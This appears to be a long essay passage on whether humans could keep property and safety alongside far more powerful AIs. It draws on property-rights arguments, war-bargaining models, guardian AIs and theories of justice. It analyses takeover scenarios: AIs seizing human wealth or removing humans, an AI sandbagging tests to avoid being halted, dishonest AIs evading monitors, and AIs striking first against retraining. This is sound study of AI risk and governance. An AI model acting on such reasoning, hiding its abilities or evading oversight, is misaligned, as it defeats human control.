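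In the right orbit, a solar panel is almost never in the dark, and Google says it can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 4 square kilometres of panels there, compared with 25 on Earth. It would also need radiators, because there is no air or water in space to carry heat away. At 60 °C, an ideal radiator gives off about 1.4 kilowatts per square metre, counting both sides, so radiating a gigawatt would take at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiator. The main obstacle is the price of getting all this into orbit. Google estimates that launch costs would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram, which it thinks could happen by the mid-2030s.

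Orbital data centres would take up almost no land and send little back to Earth except data, though those in low orbits would still be partly subject to the heat limit. From 650 kilometres up, Earth fills nearly 30% of the sky, so a satellite that radiated equally in all directions would send nearly 30% of its waste heat back to the planet. Compared with computers on the ground, that allows fewer than two extra doublings. Satellites further out, or with radiators facing away from Earth, would send back much less heat.

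Moving data centres into orbit would help people worried about farmland and bills, at least once factories in space can build the satellites. Until then, every chip and panel has to come from Earth. The people who voted in November would also lose control over the computers, because a town in Ohio can refuse a data centre on its land but has no say over one in orbit. Smith's limit on AI's energy would have to cover space as well, and governments would have to agree on it before AI's owners, or the AIs themselves, had most of their power supply there.

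## Whether law and custom would protect a weak owner

Humans gain little from even a generous settlement if someone can take it back. The abundance argument's fifth premise is that they will keep what they receive, even though they might own only a trillionth of everything and have no way to fight off the owners of the rest. Many people already own things they couldn't defend by force. A frail pensioner couldn't stop her neighbours from taking her flat, but courts, police and custom protect her. Whether anything similar would protect humans among far more powerful AIs depends on what makes people respect property.

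### Property as a convention

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that humans could keep their property if AIs owned property too. In his view, property rights are a convention that people follow because they rely on others following it. The convention settles who sleeps in which house and gives people a reason to work, since they can keep what they earn. It doesn't require them to like each other or to be equally strong.

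Assadi's main example is Alaska, where the state and its people own about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Split equally, the seized wealth would come to about $3,000 for each American. Assadi thinks the other states hold back mainly because taking it would make everyone else fear being next and stop working and investing. American households own more than $160 trillion, so if that fear reduced the value of their property by even 1%, they would lose more than they had taken.

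He also points to Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized almost all land and factories after the revolution. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Civil war caused some of the decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the farms and factories, which would have hurt production even if nobody else had been frightened. Humans who lived off investments while AIs did all the work would not be running anything, so taking their property would disrupt production only if it frightened the AIs.

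### The fear of being next

Assadi expects the robbery of humans to frighten AIs, because AIs will differ in ability and newer ones will keep replacing older ones. A weak AI that watched stronger AIs rob humans would know that it too might one day have savings and no useful work, so it would oppose a rule that lets anyone rob the useless. The strongest AIs might never become obsolete, but they would employ weaker ones. If the weaker AIs responded by refusing to work or demanding higher pay, robbing humans could cost the strongest AIs more than they gained.

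Filan doubts that the weak AIs would think their position resembles the humans'. They might distinguish clearly between those who do some useful work and those who do none. AIs may also be easier to upgrade than people, and so have less reason to fear becoming useless. The strongest AIs could destroy the weak ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, a temptation that Americans don't face with Alaska. Assadi replies that the weak AIs could wreck their computers first. He adds that small AIs may always be best suited to some simple jobs, so the conquerors would then have to build more of them.

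Filan also points out that people who worry about how AIs will treat humans mostly still eat pigs. Assadi answers that most people have never considered the connection, and that pigs don't respect anyone's rights in return. He admits he doesn't know how people would treat animals that did.

A single AI that could do everything it needed alone would have no reason to respect property, because it would have nobody to frighten by seizing it. This could happen if AI software improved itself explosively. In early 2026, Assadi put the chance of such explosive improvement at 5–10%, because he expected shortages of chips and data to slow it down. AIs that coordinated perfectly wouldn't need property rights either, but perfect coordination would be hard because they would still have secrets from each other and trouble binding their future selves. They might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that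 enforces an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it.

Assadi argues that being better at coordination isn't in itself a reason to rob others. Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of people in ways that a man selling ice cream on a beach might never understand, yet it doesn't take his stall. Both developed under the same legal system, and Assadi wants the same for humans and AIs. He would let AIs earn wages and own property early, while they still need human institutions. He fears that otherwise they could unite against their owners, as slaves have done in revolts. He told AXRP that the risk of human extinction or something comparable would be 5–10% even with these rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

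### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue, but their argument relies on the gains from trade. Under current law, a company can delete or retrain an AI that pursues goals of its own. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and humans who expect it to strike have a reason to act before it does. In their model, each side can either leave the other alone or attack by trying to disable it permanently.

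| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or doesn't (5,000 instead of 3,000). So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

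A contract not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, both have more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. The AI also needs the right to sue anyone who damages it and the right to own property, because otherwise humans could confiscate its earnings.

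Peaceful trade has to last long enough to be worth more than a successful attack. If each deal has a fixed chance of being the last, that chance must be below 0.06%. Each side also has to trust the other. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, a side does better to attack first even if it sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other is about to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that chance has to exceed 83%. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs legal rights would help build trust by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

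In the model, trade protects humans only while they have enough to sell. They could sell land and other resources until the AIs had all they wanted. After that, peace would depend on AIs wanting human labour, which they might not if human workers used scarce energy that the AIs also needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour becomes worthless, an AI will again do best to seize what humans have. The losses from a fight could still deter it, and they suggest that humans might arrange for valuable resources to be destroyed if they lost. But an AI that could win quickly and with little loss would have no remaining reason to keep the peace.

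Foreign companies and non-citizens keep their property in the United States even though they cannot vote in national elections. Governments rarely tax such owners into ruin, because they would lose the business these owners bring. People who lived on dividends while AIs did all the work would bring no business except their own spending, and AIs could take that money without selling them anything. In the abundance argument, humans are in this position, so the argument depends on Assadi's version of the case for property rights.

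### Rights that nobody has to respect

Sceptics reply that a property right is a database entry that matters only because a state will use force to uphold it. If superintelligent AIs became stronger than every state, they could ignore the database. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky comparing the assertion of human property rights against a superintelligence to waving a card written in crayon at the sea.

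This comparison suits a single AI that answers to nobody. If there are many AIs, they could enforce property rights themselves, as Assadi hopes, but they could also recognise only one another's property. Countries similarly respect each other's borders, because war would usually leave them worse off, but don't respect the territories of wolves.

Zvi thinks that AIs allowed to own capital would end up with nearly all of it even if they respected human property. If humans weren't losing their wealth fast enough, he would expect the AIs to join together to take it while still respecting each other's property. He says this has often happened to groups that had little power and a large share of the wealth. By that reasoning, humans with a trillionth of everything would be less tempting targets than humans with half. Zvi also argues that people with no capital, no useful labour and no leverage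 could live only on charity, public or private, though supporting them would take very little of such a rich economy.

A much cleverer party can also take property without breaking the law. Thomas Jefferson described one method in an 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory. Government trading posts would let influential Native Americans run up debts, then pay them off by giving up land. An AI could likewise offer people loans they couldn't repay, or persuade them to sign contracts they didn't understand. A loyal AI adviser could warn them, if it was as capable as the AI on the other side. Some critics of *AI 2040* want a ban on selling galaxies, which would block many such deals, but somebody would have to enforce it.

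Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that humans would keep nothing if AIs were hostile to their makers' aims. But he thinks property could survive if AIs follow their *specifications*, the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. Companies use these to instruct a model to serve its users and obey the law, much as they might instruct a good remote worker. A chief executive who wanted a superintelligence to obey him alone would have to rewrite the specification openly or deceive his own staff, and either would be hard. Alexander also expects superintelligence to arrive soon after AIs that work like good employees. Existing companies, governments and money might therefore carry over because nobody had time to replace them.

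Alexander's critics object that companies wrote these specifications for chatbots, and that models trained on them have still cheated on programming tasks. A model that follows its specification in familiar situations may not do so once it is powerful enough to ignore everyone. The people who control a specification could also change it in small steps that each looked harmless. Alexander presents his account as one of many possible futures. If he is right, human property is safe because the AIs are obedient, even if they have no fear for their own property. If obedience fails, humans again depend on the AIs' self-interest, or on whatever kindness they have.

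### What decided earlier cases

Many people have owned something they couldn't defend, and some of them had a protector. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868 and still exists, surrounded by neighbours that gain from a peaceful Europe. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. Kuwait had nearly a tenth of the world's known oil, which gave outsiders a reason to care who owned it. But when Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, the United Nations condemned the invasion, no country sent an army to reverse it, and the occupation lasted 24 years.

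A protector can also leave. Assadi argued on the AXRP podcast that conquerors rarely take everything, and gave the example of Hyderabad's royal family, which kept its lands throughout British rule in India. India annexed Hyderabad in 1948, a year after the British left. Some AIs could protect humans, but they would have to be both loyal and strong.

Pensioners mostly rely on belonging to the same society as the people who support them. They can vote, and workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves. Assadi notes that a rule against feeding those who don't work would be bad for anyone who plans to retire. He puts little weight on the comparison between pensioners and humans who depend on AIs, because people have special customs about the old and AIs may never want to retire. AIs also lack the self-interest workers have in supporting pensioners, since no AI will become a human.

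India's princes are a closer parallel. Around the time of independence, hundreds of them gave up their states in return for tax-free annual payments, which the constitution guaranteed and their successors generally inherited. Although the payments took a small fraction of 1% of the national budget, India amended its constitution in 1971 to abolish them. It left the princes their palaces and other private property. Millions of Indians owned houses and land and had reason to oppose a general attack on ownership, but only the princes received these payments.

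When the Spanish conquered the Aztecs, they took the gold and made ordinary people pay tribute and work for them. Yet the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. Assadi says this was because the country was easier to run with rulers its people already recognised. The city of Tlaxcala, which had fought on the Spanish side, kept some of its lands. Both had something the conquerors needed. An AI that could run Earth without human help would have less use for local rulers or allies.

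The Cherokee did much of what might be expected to protect a weak owner. By the 1820s, they had treaties with the United States, modern farms and a written constitution. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. But settlers wanted the land, and President Andrew Jackson would not protect the Cherokee from them. In 1835 American officials signed a treaty with a small faction that had no authority from the Cherokee government. The army then used the treaty to force about 16,000 people west, and by a common estimate 4,000 of them died.

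Assadi calls the removal policy irrational because it taught other Native nations not to trust American promises and made wars with them more costly. That may be true, but it didn't stop the removal. The fear of being next also stayed among Native nations. White landowners in Georgia had no reason to think they would lose their farms, and many expected to gain new ones.

Assadi's hardest case is Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the inhabitants in the early 1800s and officials moved most of the survivors to a smaller island. The Tasmanians had no government that could sign a treaty, no place in the colonists' legal system and far weaker weapons. Assadi thinks humans would be safer because AIs would start out within human law. The Cherokee case suggests that a shared legal system isn't enough to protect the weaker side if the stronger side can decide when to apply it.

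### Telling one owner from another

Fear spreads most easily when nobody knows who the next victim will be. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign traders who lent money to a Portuguese merchant couldn't recover it if the Inquisition arrested him, so they became reluctant to do any business in Portugal. This is the reaction Assadi predicts. The Inquisition continued anyway, because it kept the property and the loss of trade fell on the whole country.

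Taking a weaker group's property is safer when a clear line separates that group from the takers. In 1803, German princes who had lost land to France compensated themselves with nearly all the territories ruled by bishops and abbots, along with 45 of the 51 self-governing cities. Three years later, the larger states absorbed dozens of smaller princes' states, including some whose rulers had stood by in 1803. That prospect hadn't prevented the first seizures, and Bavaria and Württemberg gained from both rounds. The princes who lost their states in 1806 generally kept their private estates, as India's princes later did.

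A superintelligence could easily tell a human from an AI, but might find it harder to separate their property. If a human owned shares in a company whose other shareholders were AIs, taking only the human's shares would mean tampering with the register that also protected the AIs' shares. A planet reserved for humans, or an allowance paid only to them, would be much easier to single out. Humans might therefore be safer with ordinary shares in the same companies as AIs than with a special settlement of their own. But shares are easier to lose in a bad bargain, and they wouldn't give humans a place to live if an AI took Earth.

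### When being small helps

A small holding offers little to steal. If humans owned a trillionth of everything and all the AIs decided together whether to take it, the AIs would lose more than they gained if the theft reduced the value of their own property by more than a trillionth. San Marino seems to have understood this advantage in 1797, when it turned down Napoleon's offer of extra territory. Its neighbours therefore had no land to reclaim from it after his defeat.

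An AI acting alone would have more reason to steal, since it would keep all the loot and share the damage with everyone else. With a million equally rich AIs, each would suffer only a millionth of any general loss of trust. Theft would then be profitable unless it reduced the AIs' combined wealth by more than a millionth. But each AI would also own a million times as much as the humans, so even a one-in-a-million chance of forfeiting its property would deter it.

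An AI that owned almost nothing would be harder to deter, because a trillionth of everything would be an enormous fortune to it. Filan worries that even if robbing humans made no sense for any AI, each might have a 0.5% chance of doing it anyway, and that one robbery would weaken the rule against it for the rest. If such AIs acted independently, the chance of at least one robbery would be 39% with 100 of them and 99% with 1,000.

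Someone therefore has to punish thieves, and humans may own too little to make that worthwhile. If humans owned a trillionth of all resources and stopping one theft took a billionth, the defenders would use a thousand times as much as the humans owned. Self-interested AIs would do this only to protect themselves, if letting the thief go raised their own risk of losing everything by more than one in a billion. That is easy to believe when human and AI property are mixed. But if AIs didn't see robbing humans as a threat to one another, they would have nothing to gain by stepping in.

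Being small also protects a holding only if the AI gives up little by leaving it alone. A trillionth of the endowment in distant stars would tempt almost nobody. Earth is a far smaller part of the total, but in a race between AIs whose industries doubled every week, an AI that paused for a month to protect the people on Earth could lose nearly half of the endowment. It would have a strong reason to break the rule, and its rivals would have little reason to pause to enforce it.

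## Whether a promise survives a shift in power

Humans can demand the best terms early, while they can still switch off the computers that AIs run on. But they will need AIs to honour those terms much later, when the AIs may be stronger than any army. An AI could promise generous terms in good faith and later gain both the power and a reason to break that promise.

Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. It can cause a fight even when a deal would leave both sides better off and neither is hiding anything. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a truce. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

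Fearon also discusses 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Germany and Austria had less reason to attack. But everyone could see that a stronger Russia would push harder there. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

### When the weakening side prefers to fight

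Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when a side that is losing power is better off fighting immediately. In his model, two sides share a flow of benefits worth 1 unit a year. They can agree on how to divide this year's benefits but can't commit to a division for later years. Either side can start a war, which destroys some of the benefits and gives the rest to the winner permanently.

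Suppose the AI is gaining power and humans are losing it. Humans prefer to fight now if

δ*A*₁ − *A*₀ > *B* − (*A*₀ + *H*₀)

- *A*₀ and *H*₀ are what the AI and humans could each expect from a war this year, counting all later benefits.
- *A*₁ is what the AI could expect from a war next year.
- δ is how much a unit that arrives next year is worth today.
- *B* is the value of all present and future benefits, which equals 1 / (1 − δ).

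The left side is how much the AI's position improves in a year, and the right side is how much humans and the AI together save by keeping the peace.

Let δ be 0.99, so *B* is 100, and suppose a war destroys a fifth of everything. The AI has a 40% chance of winning this year and a 90% chance next year. Then *A*₀ is 32, *H*₀ is 48 and *A*₁ is 72. The left side is 39 and the right side is 20, so humans fight.

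Humans fight even though an even split would give each side 50, which is more than either expects from a war. The AI can't credibly promise that split, because from next year it could get 72 by force. The most it can credibly offer is all of this year's benefits and the 28 that remains later after it takes its 72. That is worth 1 + 0.99 × 28, or about 29, which is less than the 48 humans can expect by fighting.

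If both sides are very patient, the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the AI's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points satisfies the condition.

A much slower shift can also lead to war if the AI dictates the terms. Powell's later model, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, lets the rising side make take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it keeps everything that peace saves. The AI then has to compensate humans for each year's decline in power out of that year's benefits. With similar numbers, humans would fight if their chance of winning fell by even 0.7 percentage points in a year. Powell notes that loans or outside aid can help, because they let the rising side pay more in advance.

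Simon Goldstein, who wrote *AI Rights for Human Safety* with Peter Salib, expects this problem to be especially severe between humans and AIs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he points out that AI abilities can jump suddenly and that AIs may improve themselves, and he suggests capping the growth of their capabilities. But he limits his analysis to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity, because bargaining models explain little about conflicts in which one side is far more powerful than the other.

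### How abundance changes the calculation

Fearon observes that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. Humans with satiable preferences have the opposite concern. Even a peace that left them a trillionth of everything would suit them well, but they have to fear that the AI will leave them nothing.

The worked example assumes that humans value each unit of resources equally. Suppose instead that a megawatt each gets them halfway to complete satisfaction, so a trillionth of the cosmic endowment gives them practically all they want. If the AI will certainly leave them that much, they lose almost nothing by growing weaker, whereas a war now carries a 40% chance of losing everything. If the AI will leave them nothing with probability π, they should still wait as long as π is below 40%. The limit would be higher if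 we also counted deaths in a war that humans won.

People who need a twentieth of a star to be half satisfied would want a gift larger than a trillionth. They would prefer the 60% chance of victory even to a completely reliable promise of a trillionth, which would only half satisfy them. If promised ten trillionths, they should wait if π is below 34%, and raising the gift to a millionth would raise that limit only to 40%. Once humans can expect a few trillionths, the size of their share hardly matters compared with whether they get it at all.

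Humans might also be able to halt AI development without a war. Someone who thinks an ordinary life today is nine-tenths as good as a life of plenty should let development continue only if π is below 10%. So the more easily people are satisfied, the less they should risk for growth. A patient who hopes AI will cure a fatal disease would reasonably accept more risk.

And π has to cover the whole future. For humans to have a 90% chance of keeping their share for a billion years, the risk that the AI breaks its promise must average less than about one in ten billion a year.

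Economic growth doesn't improve humans' bargaining position. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an indifferent AI that no longer needs humans. In this model, humans can bargain for a life as good as the one they had before AI only if the damage they can do, as a share of the AI's economy, exceeds the share they need. Growth shrinks both shares equally. If people need 20 terawatts, they have to be able to deprive the AI of more than 20 terawatts, however rich it becomes.

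### Guarding humans or removing them

An AI with no use for the last trillionth of cosmic resources might still kill humans for its own security. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He expects an AI to find it easier to take humans apart than to secure all its infrastructure against such a rival. It could watch everyone instead, but clever people would keep trying to evade surveillance.

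Carl Shulman replied in the discussion that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with human bodies. These guards could also run the human habitat and control its technology. If each guard ran on 20 watts, as a brain does, five of them would use as much power as one body. Five guards for each of 8.2 billion people would then use 820 gigawatts, or two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. If each guard needed a 700-watt chip, the total would be 29 terawatts, which is more than humanity now uses but less than a tenth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

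Shulman's reply is convincing for a mature AI society, which would probably have similar guards everywhere to protect it from other AIs. Soares's argument is stronger for a young AI still confined to Earth. Christiano thinks a powerful AI could easily make itself safe from humans, but he accepts that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak one to win a conflict.

Powell describes a related choice between deterring an enemy indefinitely and fighting it once. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union would push the United States into either war or dictatorship. In Powell's model, if two patient sides together spend more on arms than fighting would destroy, at least one of them prefers war.

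Guarding against humans would use less of a mature AI's resources than almost any war would destroy. The AI would have more reason to worry that its guards might fail. If it would give up only a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, it would remove humans once it saw more than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything to a rival they built. Christiano guessed that a moderately advanced civilisation could get the risk well below that by using much less than a trillionth of its resources, but nobody has yet designed the security technology this would require.

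Guards would also leave humans subject to the AI. They would have to watch every workshop and computer to be sure that nobody built a rival, and stop people from making anything that could threaten the AI. Humans could then safely promise not to attack, but they could not punish an AI that broke its own promise. Mohseni compares them to domestic animals, which survive on terms set by the stronger species. Guarded humans might each own a star's worth of energy and still be unable to choose who controlled it.

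### Places that are hard to capture

Humans would need promises less under *defence dominance*, where holding a place takes far fewer resources than seizing it. This might be the case between stars, because an attacker has to bring its forces across light years while the defender can draw on a whole sun.

Suppose an attacker has to spend *R* times as much as the defender, and humans spend a fraction *f* of their holding on defence. An attacker that wants only the holding spends more than it gains if *R* × *f* is more than 1. If *R* is 100, humans need to spend just over 1%. The attacker's total wealth doesn't matter, so this holds even if humans own only a trillionth of all resources.

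But an AI that feared a human-built rival might spend far more than the humans' holding was worth. If it spent a billionth of everything, and humans still put 1% of their trillionth into defence, *R* would have to exceed 100,000. Defence dominance also protects whoever already controls a place, so it would not help people on Earth if the AI's factories and robots were already there. And humans would have to trust the AIs that designed and ran their defences.

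One way to strengthen defence without strengthening attack is to build *active shields*, which Drexler proposed in 1987. These are weapons with built-in limits that let them respond to aggression but not start a war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss them as one way the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. The weapons would have to recognise aggression reliably. An AI that could design them could presumably also design weapons without the limits, so humans would need assurance that no unrestricted weapons existed.

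### Handing over power in stages

Fearon suggests that a rising power can avoid an attack by giving away some sources of its new strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. An AI could similarly build industry and defences that humans control at each stage of its growth, before humans allowed the next. Mohseni recommends setting up such arrangements while people can still halt the process, because later terms would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

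War is less likely when power shifts in small stages. Powell describes a result of Fearon's in which two states bargaining over territory never fight, as long as each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. But in that model the side making demands always asks for as much as the other will accept without fighting. Humans could therefore avoid war and still give up nearly everything through a series of small concessions.

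They would also have to know how capable the AI had become. If people planned to halt any highly capable AI, it would have a reason to do badly on their tests. In Mohseni's model, the AI hides its abilities if the loss from hiding itself is less than (1 − η)*V*, where η is the chance that the tests detect the hiding and *V* is what the AI gains by being allowed to continue. Even if the tests detect hiding 99% of the time, it is worthwhile unless that loss is more than 1% of *V*. A well-meaning AI that valued continuing would hide its abilities too, so catching an AI doing this wouldn't prove that it was hostile.

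The AI could also leave a deposit that it would lose if it broke the agreement. Patell and Guest suggest that a country could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach. Abundance makes this easier in principle. If an AI would gain only a trillionth of everything by robbing humans, a deposit slightly larger than that could deter it.

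However, the deposit would have to grow with the AI's economy, or it would soon become trivial. A strong enough AI could also seize it when it attacked. The last stage is the most dangerous because once humans have handed over their ability to stop the AI, they have no next stage to withhold. An AI that expected this could behave perfectly until then.

### AIs that keep their promises

A promise wouldn't need enforcing if the AI's values made it keep its word. Patell and Guest consider AIs that would refuse to help conquer another country even if their operators ordered them to. But developers can't yet make AIs refuse requests reliably. Outsiders would also have to check that every known AI had the right values and that nobody was secretly running an AI that lacked them.

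The promise has to pass from each AI to its successors. If each generation had a 99.9% chance of preserving it, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 generations. Patell and Guest suggest that AIs could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee. They warn that this would make mistakes in an AI's values harder to correct, and that people could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises a similar difficulty, which is that an AI's commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene. People may therefore have to choose between an AI they can correct and one whose promise nobody can change.

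Competition could also favour AIs that break their promises, because they keep more resources and grow faster. Mohseni models a population in which honest AIs leave humans a share *x* and dishonest ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a dishonest AI with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Dishonest AIs spread only if σ × *q* is less than *x*.

This favours the abundance argument when *x* is tiny. If monitors catch one cheat in ten and take a tenth of its resources, the expected penalty is 1% of those resources, which is ten billion times the penalty needed to protect a trillionth. Even if the monitors come from the same population and dishonest ones never report cheating, dishonest AIs take over only if they already make up all but about one in ten billion of that population. But in a race, an AI may have to give up far more to stay honest. If pausing to protect people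 on Earth lost an AI 45% of everything, an expected penalty of 1% would not deter it from cheating.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

If nobody can rely on the stronger party to keep its word, an independent guardian AI could enforce the agreement. Forethought develops this idea in its August 2026 essay on nightwatchmen, the enforcers that would travel on every colonising probe. They would have to be strong enough to prevent violations rather than punish them afterwards.

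Forethought thinks defence dominance would not be enough, even if it turns out to hold in space. Secure settlements could still waste vast resources racing to claim new stars. They could also create suffering that nobody outside could stop, or possibly destroy the universe, if physics allows a single settlement to do that. Forethought considers it practically certain that some settlements would do such things, because their values would slowly drift apart across billions of galaxies.

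Each nightwatchman would keep a decisive advantage over everyone else in its settlement. It would monitor large industrial projects and new superintelligences, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. It could also enforce contracts between distant settlements. For example, someone on Earth might agree to run one kind of mind if someone in Andromeda runs another. Without an enforcer in Andromeda, the person on Earth could keep running the agreed mind for two million years before learning that the other had cheated.

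Forethought acknowledges serious drawbacks. The rules could become permanent before people had thought them through. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, but if they were too narrow or too easy to change, someone would get around them. The surveillance might make life worse for people who value privacy or self-government. For that reason, the essay suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had carried the settled galaxies out of each other's reach, though this would leave nobody to prevent suffering within each one.

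A flaw shared by all nightwatchmen is another danger, because they would have overwhelming power everywhere. Using several designs would limit the damage but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. If each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, a single design gives a 1% chance of disaster everywhere. With 100 designs, the chance that at least one has the flaw is 63%, but each faulty design affects only a hundredth of the settlements. Using several designs would therefore be safer if the main danger were theft of a local holding, and much worse if one bad settlement could destroy all the others.

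The authors say they would probably oppose their own proposal without strong guarantees that nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules. Humans, or AIs they could trust, would also need to control every launch until the nightwatchmen were ready. People on Earth would still need a guardian of their own.

All these protections rely on somebody building AIs that do what they should. Mohseni makes this point about laws that still bind after humans have lost power. Either another AI has to enforce the laws or the constraint has to be part of the AI itself, so people have to trust the design of the enforcer instead of the stronger party's promise.

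Adding a guardian can greatly reduce the risk when there are many AIs. If 1,000 independent AIs each had a 0.5% chance of robbing humans, a guardian that could stop them all, but had a 5% chance of being faulty itself, would reduce the risk of a robbery from 99% to about 5%. But if there were only one AI with a 0.5% chance of robbing humans, adding that guardian would leave them worse off.

A guardian is also more useful if it is easier to check than the AIs it controls. A narrow rule such as "let nobody take this planet" may be easier to test than everything an AI cares about. But if a company trained the guardian and the other AIs by the same method, they might share a hidden flaw, which people would have to find while they could still switch the guardian off.

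## What stays at stake when everyone has enough

Suppose an AI gives humans a trillionth of the cosmic endowment and a reliable guardian protects that share, so that everyone is rich and safe. According to the abundance argument, it then matters little that the AI has the rest. People could still object that the split is unfair, or that the AI will waste nearly all of the endowment. They might also want a say in what happens beyond their own share.

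### When justice has no use

David Hume argues in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that property rules exist only because they are useful. He imagines a world where nature supplies everything anyone could want. If someone took your dinner, you could pick up another just as good, so nobody would bother to call anything theirs. People already treat air this way. Hume adds that a country with plenty of land but little water might treat water as property but not land.

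Hume thinks justice is equally useless towards rational creatures so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. He says we ought to treat them gently, but they couldn't own anything against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

The abundance argument puts humans in both of Hume's situations, since they have more than they can use and can't resist the AI. If Hume is right, the division matters little, because humans have no reason to complain that the AI's share is larger. But his reasoning also implies that they have no right to their own share.

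In Hume's happy world everyone is satisfied, but an AI with linear preferences never would be, because it would value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. It would therefore always have a use for whatever humans held. If it took Earth, nobody could simply replace it.

Hume also saw that powerful people can exaggerate how far above others they are. He believed Europeans were superior to Native Americans, but wrote that this superiority "tempted us to imagine ourselves" as far above them as humans are above animals, and that Europeans then abandoned justice and even humanity. He says women in many countries could own nothing because men acting together were stronger, but women could usually charm some men into breaking ranks. Humans might likewise find allies among AIs.

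In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) says that questions of justice arise under *moderate scarcity*, when resources are neither so plentiful that people needn't cooperate nor so scarce that cooperation must fail. He credits Hume with the idea, but he measures scarcity by people's demands, which include religious and moral aims as well as appetites. Someone who would be comfortable on one moon may also believe that the galaxies should be full of happy people, and a trillionth of the cosmic endowment can't meet that demand. By Rawls's test, even the whole endowment is scarce as long as somebody has a use for all of it.

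Rawls also assumes that no party can dominate the rest, which would be false after an AI takeover. But he denies that dividing things by each side's power to threaten is justice at all. He discusses a 1955 example by Richard Braithwaite, who used bargaining theory to divide evenings between two musicians. The trumpeter would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while the pianist would rather have silence. The trumpeter therefore gets 26 evenings and the pianist 17. Rawls points out that the same method would let a drummer play as often as he liked if he didn't care whether the other musician played.

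An AI that would lose almost nothing in a fight is in the drummer's position. We may be able to use Nash's rule to predict roughly what humans could get from such an AI, but if Rawls is right, we can't use it to judge whether that share would be fair.

### Enough, or an equal part

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether everyone has enough, not whether everyone has the same, a view philosophers call *sufficientarianism*. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* quotes his observation that people who are much worse off than others "may nonetheless be doing quite well". Few people would deny that everyone should have enough. But the abundance argument also needs Frankfurt's further claim that inequality stops mattering once everyone has enough, and his critic Paula Casal objects that he hasn't established it.

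Nielsen (2017) notes that any such view can be criticized for ignoring the gap between the super-rich and people who barely have enough. He adds that it is hard to say how much is enough. A twentieth of a star per person is far more than a comfortable human life requires, but perhaps not enough for someone who wants to live as long as physics allows.

*Why not More Equality?* describes a compromise by the philosopher Liam Shields, who thinks we have different reasons for helping people once they have enough, but can still condemn huge inequalities above that level. He objects that on Frankfurt's view, nothing would be wrong with a tax that took more from the fairly rich than from the very rich. For example, if humans and an AI had to pay for the guardian that protected them both, the AI could make humans give up half of their trillionth and contribute nothing itself. Frankfurt would have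 no objection if the remaining half was enough.

Other philosophers consider unequal shares unfair at any level of wealth. Larry Temkin thinks it is bad for some to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Hillel Steiner argues that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources because nobody made them. Galaxies clearly fit that description. Doing the work of reaching a galaxy would entitle an AI to payment for its probes, but not to all the stars there.

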